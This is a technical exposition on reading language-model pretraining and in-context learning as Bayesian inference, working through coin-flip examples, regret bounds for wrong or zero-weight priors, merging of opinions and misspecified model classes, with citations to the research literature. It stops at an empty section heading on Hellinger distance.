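The two-coin box gives different forecasts from the same flips. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After 8 heads and 2 tails, the odds are 4⁶ = 4,096 to 1, so the forecast is very close to 0.8.

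| Heads in 10 flips | Forecast, uniform prior | Forecast, biases 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |
| 6 | 0.5833 | 0.7647 |
| 8 | 0.7500 | 0.7999 |
| 10 | 0.9167 | 0.8000 |

Each forecast in the table is the best possible for sequences drawn from its own prior. Ten heads in a row raise the first forecast above 0.9, but the second cannot exceed 0.8 because the box contains no coin with a higher bias.

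A network can acquire such a prior from its training sequences alone. Feder and Urbanke trained one small transformer on coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8 and another on coins with uniform biases, then tested both on the same sequences from the 0.2 and 0.8 coins. Over 256 predictions, the first network's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the two exact Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits.

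### Inference over sources and inference over weights

A network with fixed weights can be Bayesian about the source of a sequence (as explained in the first section). Being Bayesian about the weights too would mean averaging the predictions of many possible networks.

Suppose a box contains an unknown mix of two kinds of coin, one landing heads with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.8. The training data are four long sequences of flips, three of them clearly from 0.8 coins. The unknown share of 0.8 coins corresponds to a network's weights. Maximum likelihood sets it to 3/4, so the model forecasts a head on the first flip of a new sequence with probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. A developer with a uniform prior over the share would average over all its possible values. By the rule of succession, the next coin is then a 0.8 coin with probability 4/6, and the forecast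 is 0.6. Both models then infer the kind of coin from the flips, but only the second also accounts for uncertainty about the share.

More training sequences reduce the difference. If 3,000 out of 4,000 sequences came from 0.8 coins, the two estimates of the share would differ by about 0.0001. Gordon, Bronskill and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning Probabilistic Inference for Prediction*, use this reasoning to justify using single values for the parameters that all tasks share, and distributions over the parameters specific to one task. Data from all the tasks help estimate the shared parameters, while a new task may come with only a few examples.

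The derivation therefore supports a Bayesian reading of pretrained models only with respect to sources, not weights. Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don’t overfit, and don’t need Bayes if you only train for one epoch*, argues that large language models have little need for a posterior over weights. If training uses each example only once, each example is a draw from the true distribution that is independent of the current weights. Its gradient is then an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss on new data. Averaging over a posterior on the weights would minimise that expected loss too. The argument fails when training repeats examples, because the weights already depend on them.

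Aitchison's argument shows that the two methods have the same objective, but not that they perform equally well with limited data. The developer with four sequences used each one once and still had an uncertain estimate of the share, so single-pass training leaves some estimation error.

### Masked pretraining

Some models, such as the language model BERT, learn by filling gaps in text instead of predicting the next token. BERT trains with 15 per cent of the tokens masked. *On Masked Pre-training and the Marginal Likelihood* (Moreno-Muñoz, Recasens and Hauberg, 2023) connects this method to the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data after averaging over hidden variables. The Bayes mixture is a marginal likelihood in this sense. In Bayesian statistics the term often implies averaging over the parameters too, but Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues keep the weights fixed.

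Their proof uses the fact that the chain rule works in any order. For a text of two tokens,

log q(x₁, x₂) = log q(x₁) + log q(x₂ | x₁) = log q(x₂) + log q(x₁ | x₂)

Averaging the two versions and grouping the terms by the number of masked tokens gives

log q(x₁, x₂) = ½ [log q(x₁) + log q(x₂)] + ½ [log q(x₂ | x₁) + log q(x₁ | x₂)]

The first bracket contains the scores with both tokens masked, and the second contains the scores with one token masked. For longer texts, the log marginal likelihood is likewise the average score per masked token, summed over every possible number of masked tokens. This equality requires all the conditional probabilities to come from a single joint distribution, and a network that fills gaps is not guaranteed to meet that condition.

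A fixed masking rate includes only one term of the sum, so it gives a biased estimate. Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues tested this on a simple Gaussian model whose marginal likelihood they could calculate exactly. When they masked 20 per cent of the values, the masked score settled at a constant distance from the true value, but the exact marginal likelihood still rose to the level of the model that had generated the data. The Gaussian model could represent the true distribution, so that distribution was optimal at any masking rate. A misspecified model has no such common optimum, so a fixed rate could favour different parameters from the full sum.

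### De Finetti's theorem

A theorem by the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti shows when data can be treated as if they came from hidden sources drawn from a prior, even though nobody produced the text on the web that way. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering its items doesn't change its probability. By the theorem, any infinite exchangeable sequence of heads and tails has the same distribution as repeated flips of a single coin whose bias was drawn from some prior. Later versions extend this to other kinds of data.

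An urn starts with one red and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. After k red balls in n draws, the urn holds k + 1 red balls out of n + 2, so the probability of drawing red next is (k + 1) / (n + 2). This is also the probability of heads on the next flip of a coin after k heads in n flips, given a uniform prior on the coin's bias. The urn has no hidden bias, but its draws have the same distribution as the flips of such a coin, so nobody could distinguish the two from any amount of data.

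The theorem applies only to sequences that could continue forever. If someone draws both balls from the urn without putting any back, the two possible orders are equally likely, but the colours always differ. Two flips of the same coin differ at most half the time, whatever its bias, so no mixture of coins reproduces these draws.

*Pre-training and in-context learning IS Bayesian inference a la De Finetti* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to pretrained models. Ye and colleagues expect exchangeability between larger units, such as documents or question-answer pairs in a prompt, but not between tokens, because the order of words in a sentence matters. If such units are exchangeable under a model's predictions, those predictions alone define a prior and a posterior, even if nobody has specified a hidden variable. Ordinary transformers encode the position of each token and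 do not automatically have this property. Of the several ways Ye and colleagues tried to add it, changing which parts of the input each position can draw on worked best.

Without a restriction such as exchangeability, the Bayesian description is uninformative, because any distribution over texts is a Bayes mixture if each complete text counts as a source that can generate only itself. The posterior then covers all the texts that begin with the given prefix, and its forecast is the ordinary next-token probability. A Bayesian account of language models is therefore informative only if it specifies what the sources are.

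### Hidden concepts in text

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) propose in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that the source of a document is a hidden concept that shapes the whole text. For example, a short biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, and a model that infers this pattern from the opening sentences can better predict the rest. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) gives a wider range of possible concepts, from writing style to the coefficients of a regression problem.

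Xie and colleagues use this idea to explain how a model can learn a task from a few examples. The prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was" is unusual text, because biographies rarely go straight from a nationality to another person's name. But if each example fits the biography pattern much better than the alternatives, the posterior will still concentrate on that pattern, and "Polish" becomes the likely continuation.

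Their theorem makes this precise for a pretraining distribution in which each concept is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token from each. Every example in the prompt provides evidence for the right concept, and they measure this evidence with a sum of KL divergences. The awkward transitions between examples introduce errors. If the evidence per example exceeds the error for every rival concept, the posterior odds of each rival shrink towards zero as examples accumulate, and the model's most likely answer becomes the correct one. The result concerns only this top answer. It assumes that the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly and that the right concept has positive prior probability.

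To test the theory, they generated about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five concepts. Transformers trained on this text were more accurate when prompts contained more examples and when the examples were longer. In-context learning failed when the training text came from a single concept or had random transitions, and when the prompts came from concepts absent from training. This is good evidence that training on a mixture of sources can produce in-context learning, although an experiment on artificial data cannot establish that natural text has the same structure.

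The experiments also showed that a model with lower loss can have lower in-context accuracy. In one setting, a 12-layer transformer had a validation loss of 1.33 and answered 81 per cent of the prompts correctly. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, had a slightly higher loss of 1.35 but answered 96 per cent correctly. Xie and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's similarity to hidden Markov models may explain its advantage. Loss and accuracy can differ in this way because the excess loss averages the divergence over prefixes in the training distribution, where prompts of this kind are very rare, so errors on them barely raise the loss.

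### Conditions for reaching the Bayesian forecast

*Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) summarises the theory as showing that a well-trained transformer performs approximate Bayesian inference in context.

The network must have enough capacity to represent the posterior predictive after every prefix that can occur. This is easy for coin flips, because the counts of heads and tails summarise the prefix. But Ortega and colleagues point out that if every prefix needs a different prediction, the number of predictions to represent grows exponentially with sequence length.

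There must also be enough training data. For a simplified transformer that gives every example in the prompt equal weight, Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the Bayes gap is at most of the order of

m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

apart from logarithmic factors. Here m is the number of features the network computes, N the number of training prompts and p the number of examples in each. The exponent depends on the smoothness α of the function to be learned and the dimension d of the examples. More features reduce the first term but increase the second, so a larger network needs more data. Longer prompts do not reduce the last term. Each prompt has only one source, so even a very long one says little about the prior.

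The bound applies to the weights with the lowest training loss, which gradient descent may not find. Ortega and colleagues call it a very strong assumption that training reaches this minimum. They add that predictions for sequences longer than those in training depend on how well the network generalises.

Finally, the test sequences must come from the same mixture as the training sequences. The posterior predictive has the lowest loss on average over the prior, but another predictor can do better on a particular source. Feder and Urbanke note that when they fix some of the source's parameters, a trained network can have a lower loss than the exact Bayesian predictor. For a fair coin, which the two-coin box does not contain, a constant forecast of 0.5 would have a lower loss than both the network and the Bayesian predictor.

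## The cost of a prior that does not match the data

A Bayesian predictor can consider all the possible sources of a sequence and still weight them wrongly. If the true source has positive weight, the mistake adds only a limited amount to the total log loss, however long the sequence becomes, but if the true source has zero weight, the extra loss can grow with every observation.

### A limit on the regret

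Let w(θ) be the weight that a predictor gives source θ before seeing any data, whether or not that weight is correct. Its Bayes mixture P_w gives every sequence at least w(θ) times the probability that source θ gives it, so, as in the previous section, its total regret against that source is at most log(1/w(θ)). This bound holds for each sequence as well as on average, and its proof does not depend on the sequence's length or assume that observations are independent. Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources*, call the bound trivial for any countable family of sources.

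The regret against a source of weight w is at most log₂(1/w) bits, so it grows slowly as the weight shrinks. The bound is about 6.6 bits for a weight of 1/100 and 20 bits for a weight of one in a million. Over 1,000 tokens, 20 bits is only 0.02 bits per token. Ortega and colleagues interpret log₂(1/w) as the length of the source's description in an ideal code. Their most extreme example is Solomonoff's prior, in which the sources are computer programs and a program of l bits has weight 2⁻ˡ. No computer can calculate this mixture exactly, but its regret against a 1,000-bit program is at most 1,000 bits, even on a sequence of a billion symbols.

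### The expected cost of wrong weights

A predictor with the correct weights also has some regret, because it is not given the source either. Let a(θ) be the actual share of sequences from source θ. On data from the actual mixture P_a, using the wrong weights w instead of a increases the expected total loss by KL(P_a‖P_w), the divergence between the two Bayes mixtures.

This divergence is at most KL(a‖w), the divergence between the two priors. The proof considers the source and the sequence as a pair. The actual probability of a pair is a(θ) P(x | θ), and the predictor's probability for it is w(θ) P(x | θ). In their ratio P(x | θ) cancels, which leaves a(θ) / w(θ), so the divergence between the two distributions over pairs is KL(a‖w). One can also write each probability the other way round, as the probability of the sequence times the posterior probability of the source. The same divergence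 then splits in two:

KL(a‖w) = KL(P_a‖P_w) + average over sequences of KL(a(θ | x)‖w(θ | x))

The last term is the remaining disagreement between the two posteriors. It cannot be negative, so the expected cost cannot exceed KL(a‖w).

Suppose the box holds equal numbers of 0.2 and 0.8 coins, but a predictor assumes that 99 per cent are 0.2 coins. The divergence between the priors is

0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.99) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.01) = −0.49 + 2.82 = 2.33 bits

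So the wrong prior adds at most 2.33 bits on average to the loss on a sequence, however many flips it contains. The table shows how this extra loss accumulates.

| Flips | Expected cost so far, in bits | Remaining disagreement, in bits | Cost per flip so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.02 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 1.65 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 1.52 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 2.09 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 2.31 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
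| 1,000 | 2.33 | 0.00 | 0.002 |

Almost all the extra loss from the wrong prior occurs in the first 20 flips. Over the first five, it is 0.3 bits per flip, which is a lot for anyone who only needs those forecasts.

The average also combines very different losses for the two coins. On a long sequence, the predictor loses 5.64 bits more than it would with even weights if the sequence comes from the 0.8 coin, and 0.99 bits less if it comes from the 0.2 coin, because its prior favours the 0.2 coin.

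An overconfident prior adds more loss than an overly cautious one. If 99 per cent of the coins were 0.2 coins and the predictor assumed equal numbers, the total extra loss would approach 0.92 bits on average, compared with 2.33 bits in the reverse case. With N sources, equal weights never add more than log N to the total loss on average.

### Sources with zero weight

Under Bayes' rule, a prior weight of zero stays at zero whatever the data. Suppose the predictor believes that the box contains only 0.2 coins, and someone draws a 0.8 coin. Every flip then costs an expected KL divergence of

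0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.2) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.8) = 1.2 bits

After 1,000 flips the expected regret is 1,200 bits. A prior weight of one in a million would have limited it to 20 bits. With zero weight, the expected regret reaches 20 bits after about 17 flips.

The extra loss depends on which other coins the prior includes. If the 0.8 coin is missing but a 0.79 coin has positive weight, the posterior can concentrate on the 0.79 coin, which adds only 0.0004 bits of loss per flip. Over 1,000 flips, that is less than half a bit on top of the loss incurred in finding the 0.79 coin. The extra loss still grows in proportion to length, but it is noticeable only in very long sequences.

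### Learning continuous parameters

Close neighbours also explain why a predictor can learn a coin's bias from a continuous prior, even though that prior gives every exact value zero probability. In n flips, one can estimate a bias to within about 1/√n, so biases closer together than that give nearly the same forecasts. The group of biases this close to the true bias θ has a prior probability of about w(θ)/√n, where w(θ) is now a density. Applying the log(1/w) bound to the group gives a regret of about log(1/w(θ)) + ½ log n. With d parameters, the group is a small cube with sides of about 1/√n, and the second term becomes (d/2) log n. Clarke and Barron (1990), in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods*, derived that the expected regret for independent observations approaches (d/2) log n plus a constant, and Lattimore and Hutter use this volume argument to explain the result.

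With a uniform prior on a coin's bias, the expected regret after n flips is exactly log(n + 1) minus the entropy of the number of heads. This is because the prior gives every number of heads from 0 to n the same probability, 1/(n + 1), and once the number of heads is known, every order of heads and tails is equally likely for both the predictor and the real coin. For a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, the expected regret is 2.6 bits after 100 flips, 5.9 bits after 10,000 and 9.2 bits after a million. Each hundredfold increase in the number of flips adds about 3.3 bits, which is half of log₂ 100. The total regret has no upper limit, but the regret per flip tends to zero.

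Lattimore and Hutter prove an upper bound for sequences whose observations depend on each other and whose statistics change over time:

expected regret ≤ log [1 / w(θ)] + (d/2) log [n / 2π] + ½ log det J + a term that vanishes as n grows

Here J is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sharply the average log-likelihood curves around the true parameters. When it curves more sharply, a smaller set of parameters predicts almost as well. For 100 flips of the 0.8 coin, the bound is 3.3 bits, compared with the exact value of 2.6. The theorem requires a prior density that is continuous and positive at the true parameters, and a likelihood that is equally smooth at every length.

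The prior density appears only in the first term. Halving it at the true parameters adds one bit, however long the sequence, whereas the number of parameters affects how fast the number of extra bits grows with length. In a Markov chain over 27 characters (the letters and a space), each character depends only on the one before, which leaves 702 free probabilities. Learning them all from the sequence adds about 2,300 bits for each hundredfold increase in length, once the sequence is long enough for the formula to apply. If the text were already known to come from one of 1,000 such chains, a uniform prior over them would add at most 10 bits in total.

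### Merging of opinions

In 1962 Blackwell and Dubins proved that the forecasts of two predictors with different priors converge if every event with positive probability under the first prior also has positive probability under the second. With probability one under the first prior, the total variation distance between their forecasts of the entire future goes to zero as they observe more data. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two forecasts give to any event. *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from the open-source economics project QuantEcon, gives a full proof.

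The proof uses the ratio between the probabilities that the two mixtures give to the data so far. Under the condition, this ratio settles at a finite positive value. New data then hardly change it, so both predictors must give almost the same probability to whatever comes next. For the even prior and the 99:1 prior on the box of coins, the ratio settles at 50 if the coin is a 0.8 coin and at 0.505 if it is a 0.2 coin. The base-2 logarithms of these values, 5.64 and −0.99, are the long-run differences in loss calculated above.

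QuantEcon simulates two forecasters who disagree strongly about a coin. The sceptic's prior density for the probability of heads, p, is 8(1 − p)⁷ and the optimist's is 8p⁷, so their first forecasts of heads are 0.11 and 0.89. After n flips the forecasts differ by exactly 7/(n + 9), which is 0.37 after 10 flips, 0.06 after 100 and 0.01 after 600. When the simulated coin landed heads 65 per cent of the time, the sceptic's total loss after 600 flips was 5.9 bits higher than the optimist's, close to the long-run difference of 6.3 bits. The total variation distance between their forecasts of the whole sequence of future flips was still 0.23 after those 600 flips.

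Rare sources took much longer. When QuantEcon drew the coins from the sceptic's prior, the average distance was still 0.30 after 2,000 flips. The slowest cases were coins with a probability of heads below 0.004, where the optimist's density is less than 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. If one forecaster is certain that the bias is 0.30 and the other is certain that it is 0.75, their forecasts stay 0.45 apart no matter how many flips they see.

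Agreement about the entire future is a much stricter standard than agreement about the next flip. Suppose a coin has a bias of exactly 0.65, so that its long-run frequency of heads is 0.65. A continuous prior gives that exact frequency zero probability, so the total variation distance between its forecast of the entire future and the true distribution stays at 1 after any number of flips. Its forecast of the next flip still converges to 0.65. *Compatible Measures and Merging* defines a weaker form of merging that concerns only the near future, which is closer to what log loss measures.

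In models with infinitely many parameters, the posterior can fail to converge to the true value even when the prior gives positive probability to every region around it. QuantEcon cites a 1986 paper by Diaconis and Freedman for this result.

### The training mix as a prior

Developers implicitly set the prior in pretraining when they choose the mix of data. For the ideal model, the prior weight of a source is the share of training sequences that come from it. The bounds then show what happens when people use the model on a different mix.

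Suppose one document in 1,000 in the training corpus is in Welsh, and someone gives the model only Welsh documents. If the model is an ideal predictor for its corpus, its log loss is at most 10 bits per document higher than that of an ideal predictor for Welsh alone. Doubling the share of Welsh would lower this limit by one bit. In practice, developers may have a much stronger reason to add Welsh text, because a network trained on little of it may predict Welsh badly even when the context makes the language clear. The log(1/w) bound does not cover this estimation error.

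A wrong prior matters most when a prompt is short or ambiguous. How quickly the data correct it depends on how different the sources are. If the prior odds are 99 to 1 against the 0.8 coin, the predictor needs 6.6 bits of evidence to make the odds even. Each flip of that coin provides an average of 1.2 bits in its favour over the 0.2 coin, so about six flips are enough. If the biases were instead 0.50 and 0.55, and the 0.55 coin had the low weight, each flip would provide an average of 0.007 bits, and it would take about 920 flips. The forecasts would be only slightly wrong in the meantime, and the limit on the total extra loss would be the same. However, the predictor's estimate of which coin it was would be misleading for much longer.

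### Rare tasks and heavy tails

The weight a prior gives to unusual sources depends on its shape. For linear regression with a Gaussian prior on the coefficients, Lattimore and Hutter's bound includes half the squared distance between the true coefficients and the prior mean, measured in standard deviations. With a heavy-tailed prior, whose density falls more slowly with distance, the corresponding term is much smaller for remote tasks. The table compares log₂(1/w) for a Gaussian density and a Student's t density with 3 degrees of freedom, both with one parameter and a standard deviation of 1.

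| Distance from the mean, in standard deviations | Gaussian, bits | Student's t, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 73.5 | 14.0 |

The heavier tail takes some probability from tasks at moderate distances, so it costs slightly more there and saves a great deal far out.

Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, prove a related theorem for a predictor that has seen T observations from a task θ* in its prompt. The expected divergence per observation between the true task and a task drawn from the posterior is at most

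[(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)] × log [1 / π(θ*)] / T + terms of the order of (log T) / T

where π is the density of tasks in pretraining and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, selects one member of the Rényi family of divergences, which are related to KL. The two parts have the same form as the cost of the prior and the cost of learning the parameters, each divided by the length. This bound applies to the posterior after the last observation, while a bound on regret only limits the average over all of them. The theorem assumes that the model has become the exact Bayesian predictor for π, that π is continuous with a finite variance, and that the likelihood changes smoothly with the task. If π(θ*) is zero, the error need not vanish.

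Heavier tails also have a disadvantage. A second theorem by Azizian and Hasan bounds the gap between a model's loss on new tasks and its loss on N training tasks. The bound shrinks as 1/√N and grows when observations within a sequence depend strongly on each other. It also depends on q, the highest whole-number power of the task's size that has a finite average under π. Heavier tails make q smaller, and for a very small failure probability δ, the bound contains the factor δ^(−1/q). At δ = 0.01 this factor is 10 for q = 2 and 1.6 for q = 10, although other constants in the bound also depend on q. The theorem assumes bounded, smoothly varying models and noise without heavy tails. Because it gives an upper bound, it does not prove that models trained on heavy-tailed data generalise worse.

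Azizian and Hasan's experiments on small transformers support the predicted trade-off. They trained the networks on linear regression with Gaussian and Student's t priors of equal variance, then moved the test tasks away from the centre of the prior. With unlimited training tasks, the Gaussian prior gave the lowest error for small shifts, and the heavy-tailed priors did better for large ones. With few training tasks, the heavy-tailed priors lost this advantage. All the tasks were numerical, and Azizian and Hasan leave tests on large text collections to future work.

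### Shifts in the mix of tasks

A trained network only approximates the Bayesian predictor, and its approximation may be poor on tasks that were rare in training. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, bound the effect for regression with squared error. A network trained on tasks from π and tested on tasks from μ has an expected excess error of at most

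4R √[(χ²(μ, π) + 1) × E] + 2B

R is a limit on the size of the functions, E is the network's excess error over the exact posterior mean on the pretraining tasks, and B is the error of that posterior mean on the test tasks. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures the shift from the training mix π to the test mix μ, and χ² + 1 is the sum of μ(θ)² / π(θ) over the tasks. For a 50:50 test mix and a 99:1 training mix, χ² + 1 is 25.3, and the shift multiplies the first term by about 5. If the two mixes are swapped, χ² + 1 is 1.96 and the factor is 1.4. If the test mix contains a task that was missing from training, the divergence is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

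Only the first term depends on the size of the shift, and a larger network with more training data can make it as small as desired. Ma and colleagues then consider a pretraining mix of functions with different degrees of smoothness. They prove that, with n examples of a function of d variables and smoothness β, the error is at most of the order of n^(−2β/(2β + d)). The error bound therefore shrinks faster for smoother functions, and the network achieves this rate without being given β. No predictor can achieve a faster rate, even one built using the test distribution, provided that no task's frequency in the test mix exceeds a fixed multiple of its frequency among the training tasks of that smoothness.

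The theorem assumes independent examples, Gaussian noise and weights with the lowest possible training loss. It shows that a large enough network and data set exist, but does not give their sizes. Both must grow with the size of the shift, so Ma and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may still help when the network is too small, there is too little data, the shift is large or the test tasks lie outside the training mix.

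The two papers' results on how much the pretraining distribution matters are compatible. Ma and colleagues study how fast errors fall, ignoring constant factors, and the term log(1/π) in Azizian and Hasan's bound is one of those factors. Its effect disappears with enough examples, but prompts are often short. With 30 examples and a one-parameter task 10 standard deviations from the mean, the term adds at least 2.4 bits per example to the bound under the Gaussian prior in the table, and at least 0.5 bits under the heavy-tailed prior.

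## What is learned when no model in the class is right

A model class is realisable if it contains the true distribution of the data and misspecified if it does not. No practical network can reproduce the distribution of web text exactly, so misspecification is the normal case in pretraining. With enough data, maximum likelihood then selects the KL projection, which is the member of the class with the smallest forward KL divergence from the true distribution.

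### Convergence to the closest model

Let p be the true distribution and q_θ the models in a class. On n independent texts from p, each model's average log loss approaches its cross-entropy by the law of large numbers, so the model with the smallest KL divergence from p eventually has the lowest training loss. If another model's divergence is 0.1 bits larger, its total loss is higher by about 0.1n bits, while chance fluctuations in the difference grow only as √n.

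Halbert White proved in 1982 that maximum-likelihood estimates converge to the KL projection if the projection is unique and other regularity conditions hold. Robert Berk had shown in 1966 that a Bayesian posterior also concentrates on the models with the smallest divergence. After 1,000 texts, the rival in the example is about 100 bits behind, which divides its odds by about 2¹⁰⁰ and makes almost any prior irrelevant. Which model is closest depends on how distance is measured, and reversing the direction of the KL divergence can change the choice.

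Consider a sequence of heads and tails in which each toss differs from the one before with probability 0.9. The model treats the tosses as independent, with probability θ of heads. Half the tosses are heads in the long run, so the model's expected loss per toss is

−½ log₂ θ − ½ log₂ (1 − θ)

The model's expected loss is lowest at θ = 0.5, where it is 1 bit per toss. A predictor that knows the switching rule has a loss of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits per toss, which is the entropy rate of the sequence. The difference of 0.531 bits per toss is approximation error, and more data does not reduce it.

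More data only make the estimate of θ more precise. Frequent switching keeps heads and tails in balance, so after 900 tosses the standard error of the estimate is about 0.006, compared with 0.017 for independent tosses. A precise estimate therefore doesn't show that the model is good. The KL projection matches the true share of heads, which is all that θ can adjust. A class with separate probabilities of heads after a head and after a tail contains the true process, and its best member reaches 0.469 bits.

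### Two wrong coins

Bayesian prediction can do worse than a fixed forecast when every model it considers is wrong. Suppose a coin is fair, but the predictor considers only two models, with heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 and equal prior weights. Each model has an expected loss of ½ × 0.322 + ½ × 2.322 = 1.322 bits per toss. Both have the same KL divergence from the true distribution, so the KL projection is not unique.

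As before, the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin are 4ᴰ, where D is the number of heads minus the number of tails. For a fair coin, D is a random walk with mean zero, but its average distance from zero grows with the number of tosses. After 100 tosses that distance is about 8, which corresponds to odds of 65,536 to 1. The predictor therefore puts nearly all its weight on one of the two wrong coins most of the time, and switches to the other when D changes sign. During these periods it forecasts heads with probability of about 0.2 or 0.8 and loses an average of about 1.32 bits per toss. A predictor that always weighted the two coins equally would forecast 0.5 and lose 1 bit per toss.

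The exact expected loss of the Bayes mixture over n tosses is 1.322n minus the average of log₂ [(2ᴰ + 2⁻ᴰ) / 2].

| Tosses | Bayes mixture, total bits | Fixed forecast of 0.5, total bits | Bayes mixture, bits per toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.5 | 10 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 125.1 | 100 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 1,297.7 | 1,000 | 1.30 |
| 10,000 | 13,140 | 10,000 | 1.31 |

This does not contradict the proof that the posterior predictive is optimal, because that proof assumes that the data come from the mixture. The regret bound also still holds, so the mixture's total log loss is never more than 1 bit above that of either coin, but both coins are poor standards of comparison. A forecast of 0.5 would be right if someone drew a new coin from the box before every toss, whereas the mixture assumes the same coin throughout. A network that had learned to perfectly predict sequences from the two-coin box would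 show the same swings if its prompt contained flips of a fair coin.

Enlarging the set of sources solves the problem and adds little loss. If the predictor gives a fair coin 1 per cent of the prior weight, its regret against that coin is at most 6.6 bits, however many tosses follow. If the coin is one of the original two, the change adds at most 0.015 bits to the total loss.

### A posterior that stays spread out

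The posterior over the two coins is too confident. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a different failure, in which the posterior spreads over many complicated models although a simple one is closest to the truth. They used linear regression, which models a number Y as a weighted sum of inputs plus Gaussian noise. The models differed in how many inputs they used, up to 50 or 100, and all assumed that the noise had the same variance everywhere.

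In the main experiment, only four inputs mattered. About half the data points followed the regression formula with noise of variance 1/20. For the rest, all inputs and Y were exactly zero. These points lie on the correct regression function but violate the assumption of constant noise. The closest model in the class used the right four inputs and coefficients, with a noise variance of 1/40.

Standard Bayesian averaging performed very well when the noise really was constant. When the data included the zero points, it favoured models with too many inputs, predicted Y badly and underestimated its own errors. It eventually recovered, but needed more data to do so with 100 possible inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that it might never recover with infinitely many possible inputs. Their experiments do not prove this, although Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved a similar result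 for a more artificial classification problem.

A mixture of models can represent patterns that no single member can. When the input is zero, all the regression models make nearly the same prediction, whatever their coefficients, but at other inputs their predictions differ. The mixture therefore has little spread at zero and more elsewhere, which resembles the true noise. Its log loss can be much lower than that of the best single model. Grünwald and van Ommen call this "hypercompression". Yet the mixture's average prediction of Y can be poor. They conclude that standard Bayes is fine for achieving a low log loss, and that the problems arise in other uses, such as making predictions with a small squared error.

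Their remedy is to weaken the influence of the data by raising the likelihood to a power η:

tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the posterior stays at the prior. The SafeBayes method chooses η from the data. For each candidate value, it goes through the observations in order and calculates the expected log loss on the next observation for a single model drawn from the tempered posterior. It then picks the value with the lowest total loss. This penalises a posterior whose models predict badly on their own, even if their mixture predicts well. In the experiments with zero points, SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations as with constant noise to reach the same squared error, as one would expect when half the observations carry almost no information.

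Tempering helps less once the posterior concentrates. With η = 0.1, the typical odds between the two wrong coins after 100 tosses are about 3 to 1 instead of 65,536 to 1, so the forecasts stay closer to 0.5. After 10,000 tosses, D is typically 80 away from zero, and the tempered odds reach 65,536 to 1.

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, prove a general limit on how much tempering can improve predictions. If the posterior concentrates around a single best model, its forecasts approach those of the maximum-likelihood model for every η in a fixed positive range, even if the class is misspecified. The choice of η then hardly affects predictions, and attempts to optimise it become unstable. In a simple Gaussian example with few observations, cross-validation mostly set η to either zero or infinity.

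The two papers' results are compatible because McLatchie and colleagues assume concentration, which did not occur in the regression experiment. They agree that tempering can help in small samples. In one of their experiments on coin-like data, the choice of η still affected predictions from some data sets of 100 observations. They also note that tempering cannot correct a flaw in the best model itself. In the switching example, every method that settles on θ = 0.5 misses the switching.

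### Regret against the best model in the class

When the model class is misspecified, a predictor's total extra loss is the divergence of the best model from the truth, which grows in proportion to the number of observations, plus the predictor's regret against that best model. Feder and Polyanskiy (2021), in *Sequential prediction under log-loss and misspecification*, studied whether misspecification also increases the regret.

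They compared the smallest achievable worst-case regret in three situations: the data come from the class, the observations are independent draws from any distribution at all, or the sequence is arbitrary. For Gaussians with known variance and an unknown mean in d dimensions, the worst-case regret when the class is right is approximately

(d/2) ln [n / 2πe] + ln (volume of possible means) nats

With 1,000 observations and one mean in an interval of length 10, the regret in the realisable case is 6.3 bits. For arbitrary sequences it is d/2 nats higher, or about 0.7 bits here. Feder and Polyanskiy prove that independent draws from any distribution require no more regret than the realisable case, apart from a term that vanishes as n grows.

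They also explain the result informally. If the truth is far from the class, a predictor that gives a little weight to distributions outside the class soon outperforms the best model in it. The hardest cases are therefore those where the truth is very close to the class. For the same reason, putting 1 per cent of the weight on a fair coin was enough to correct the predictor with two wrong coins.

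Two standard methods, the Bayes mixture with Jeffreys' prior and Shtarkov's predictor, do not reach this optimum exactly. Shtarkov's predictor assigns each sequence a probability proportional to its highest likelihood under any model in the class, and it has the lowest possible regret for arbitrary sequences. Feder and Polyanskiy's predictor adds protection against heavy-tailed data, in which extreme values are common.

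Predicting each observation with the maximum-likelihood model for the data so far can do much worse than the best methods. Feder and Polyanskiy cite a result by Grünwald and de Rooij that, for many one-parameter families, the regret of this method is about (c/2) log n, where c is the true variance divided by the variance under the best model. If a Gaussian model assumes a variance of 1 but the data have a variance of 4, the regret grows four times as fast as with the best methods.

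### Hellinger distance and sequence length

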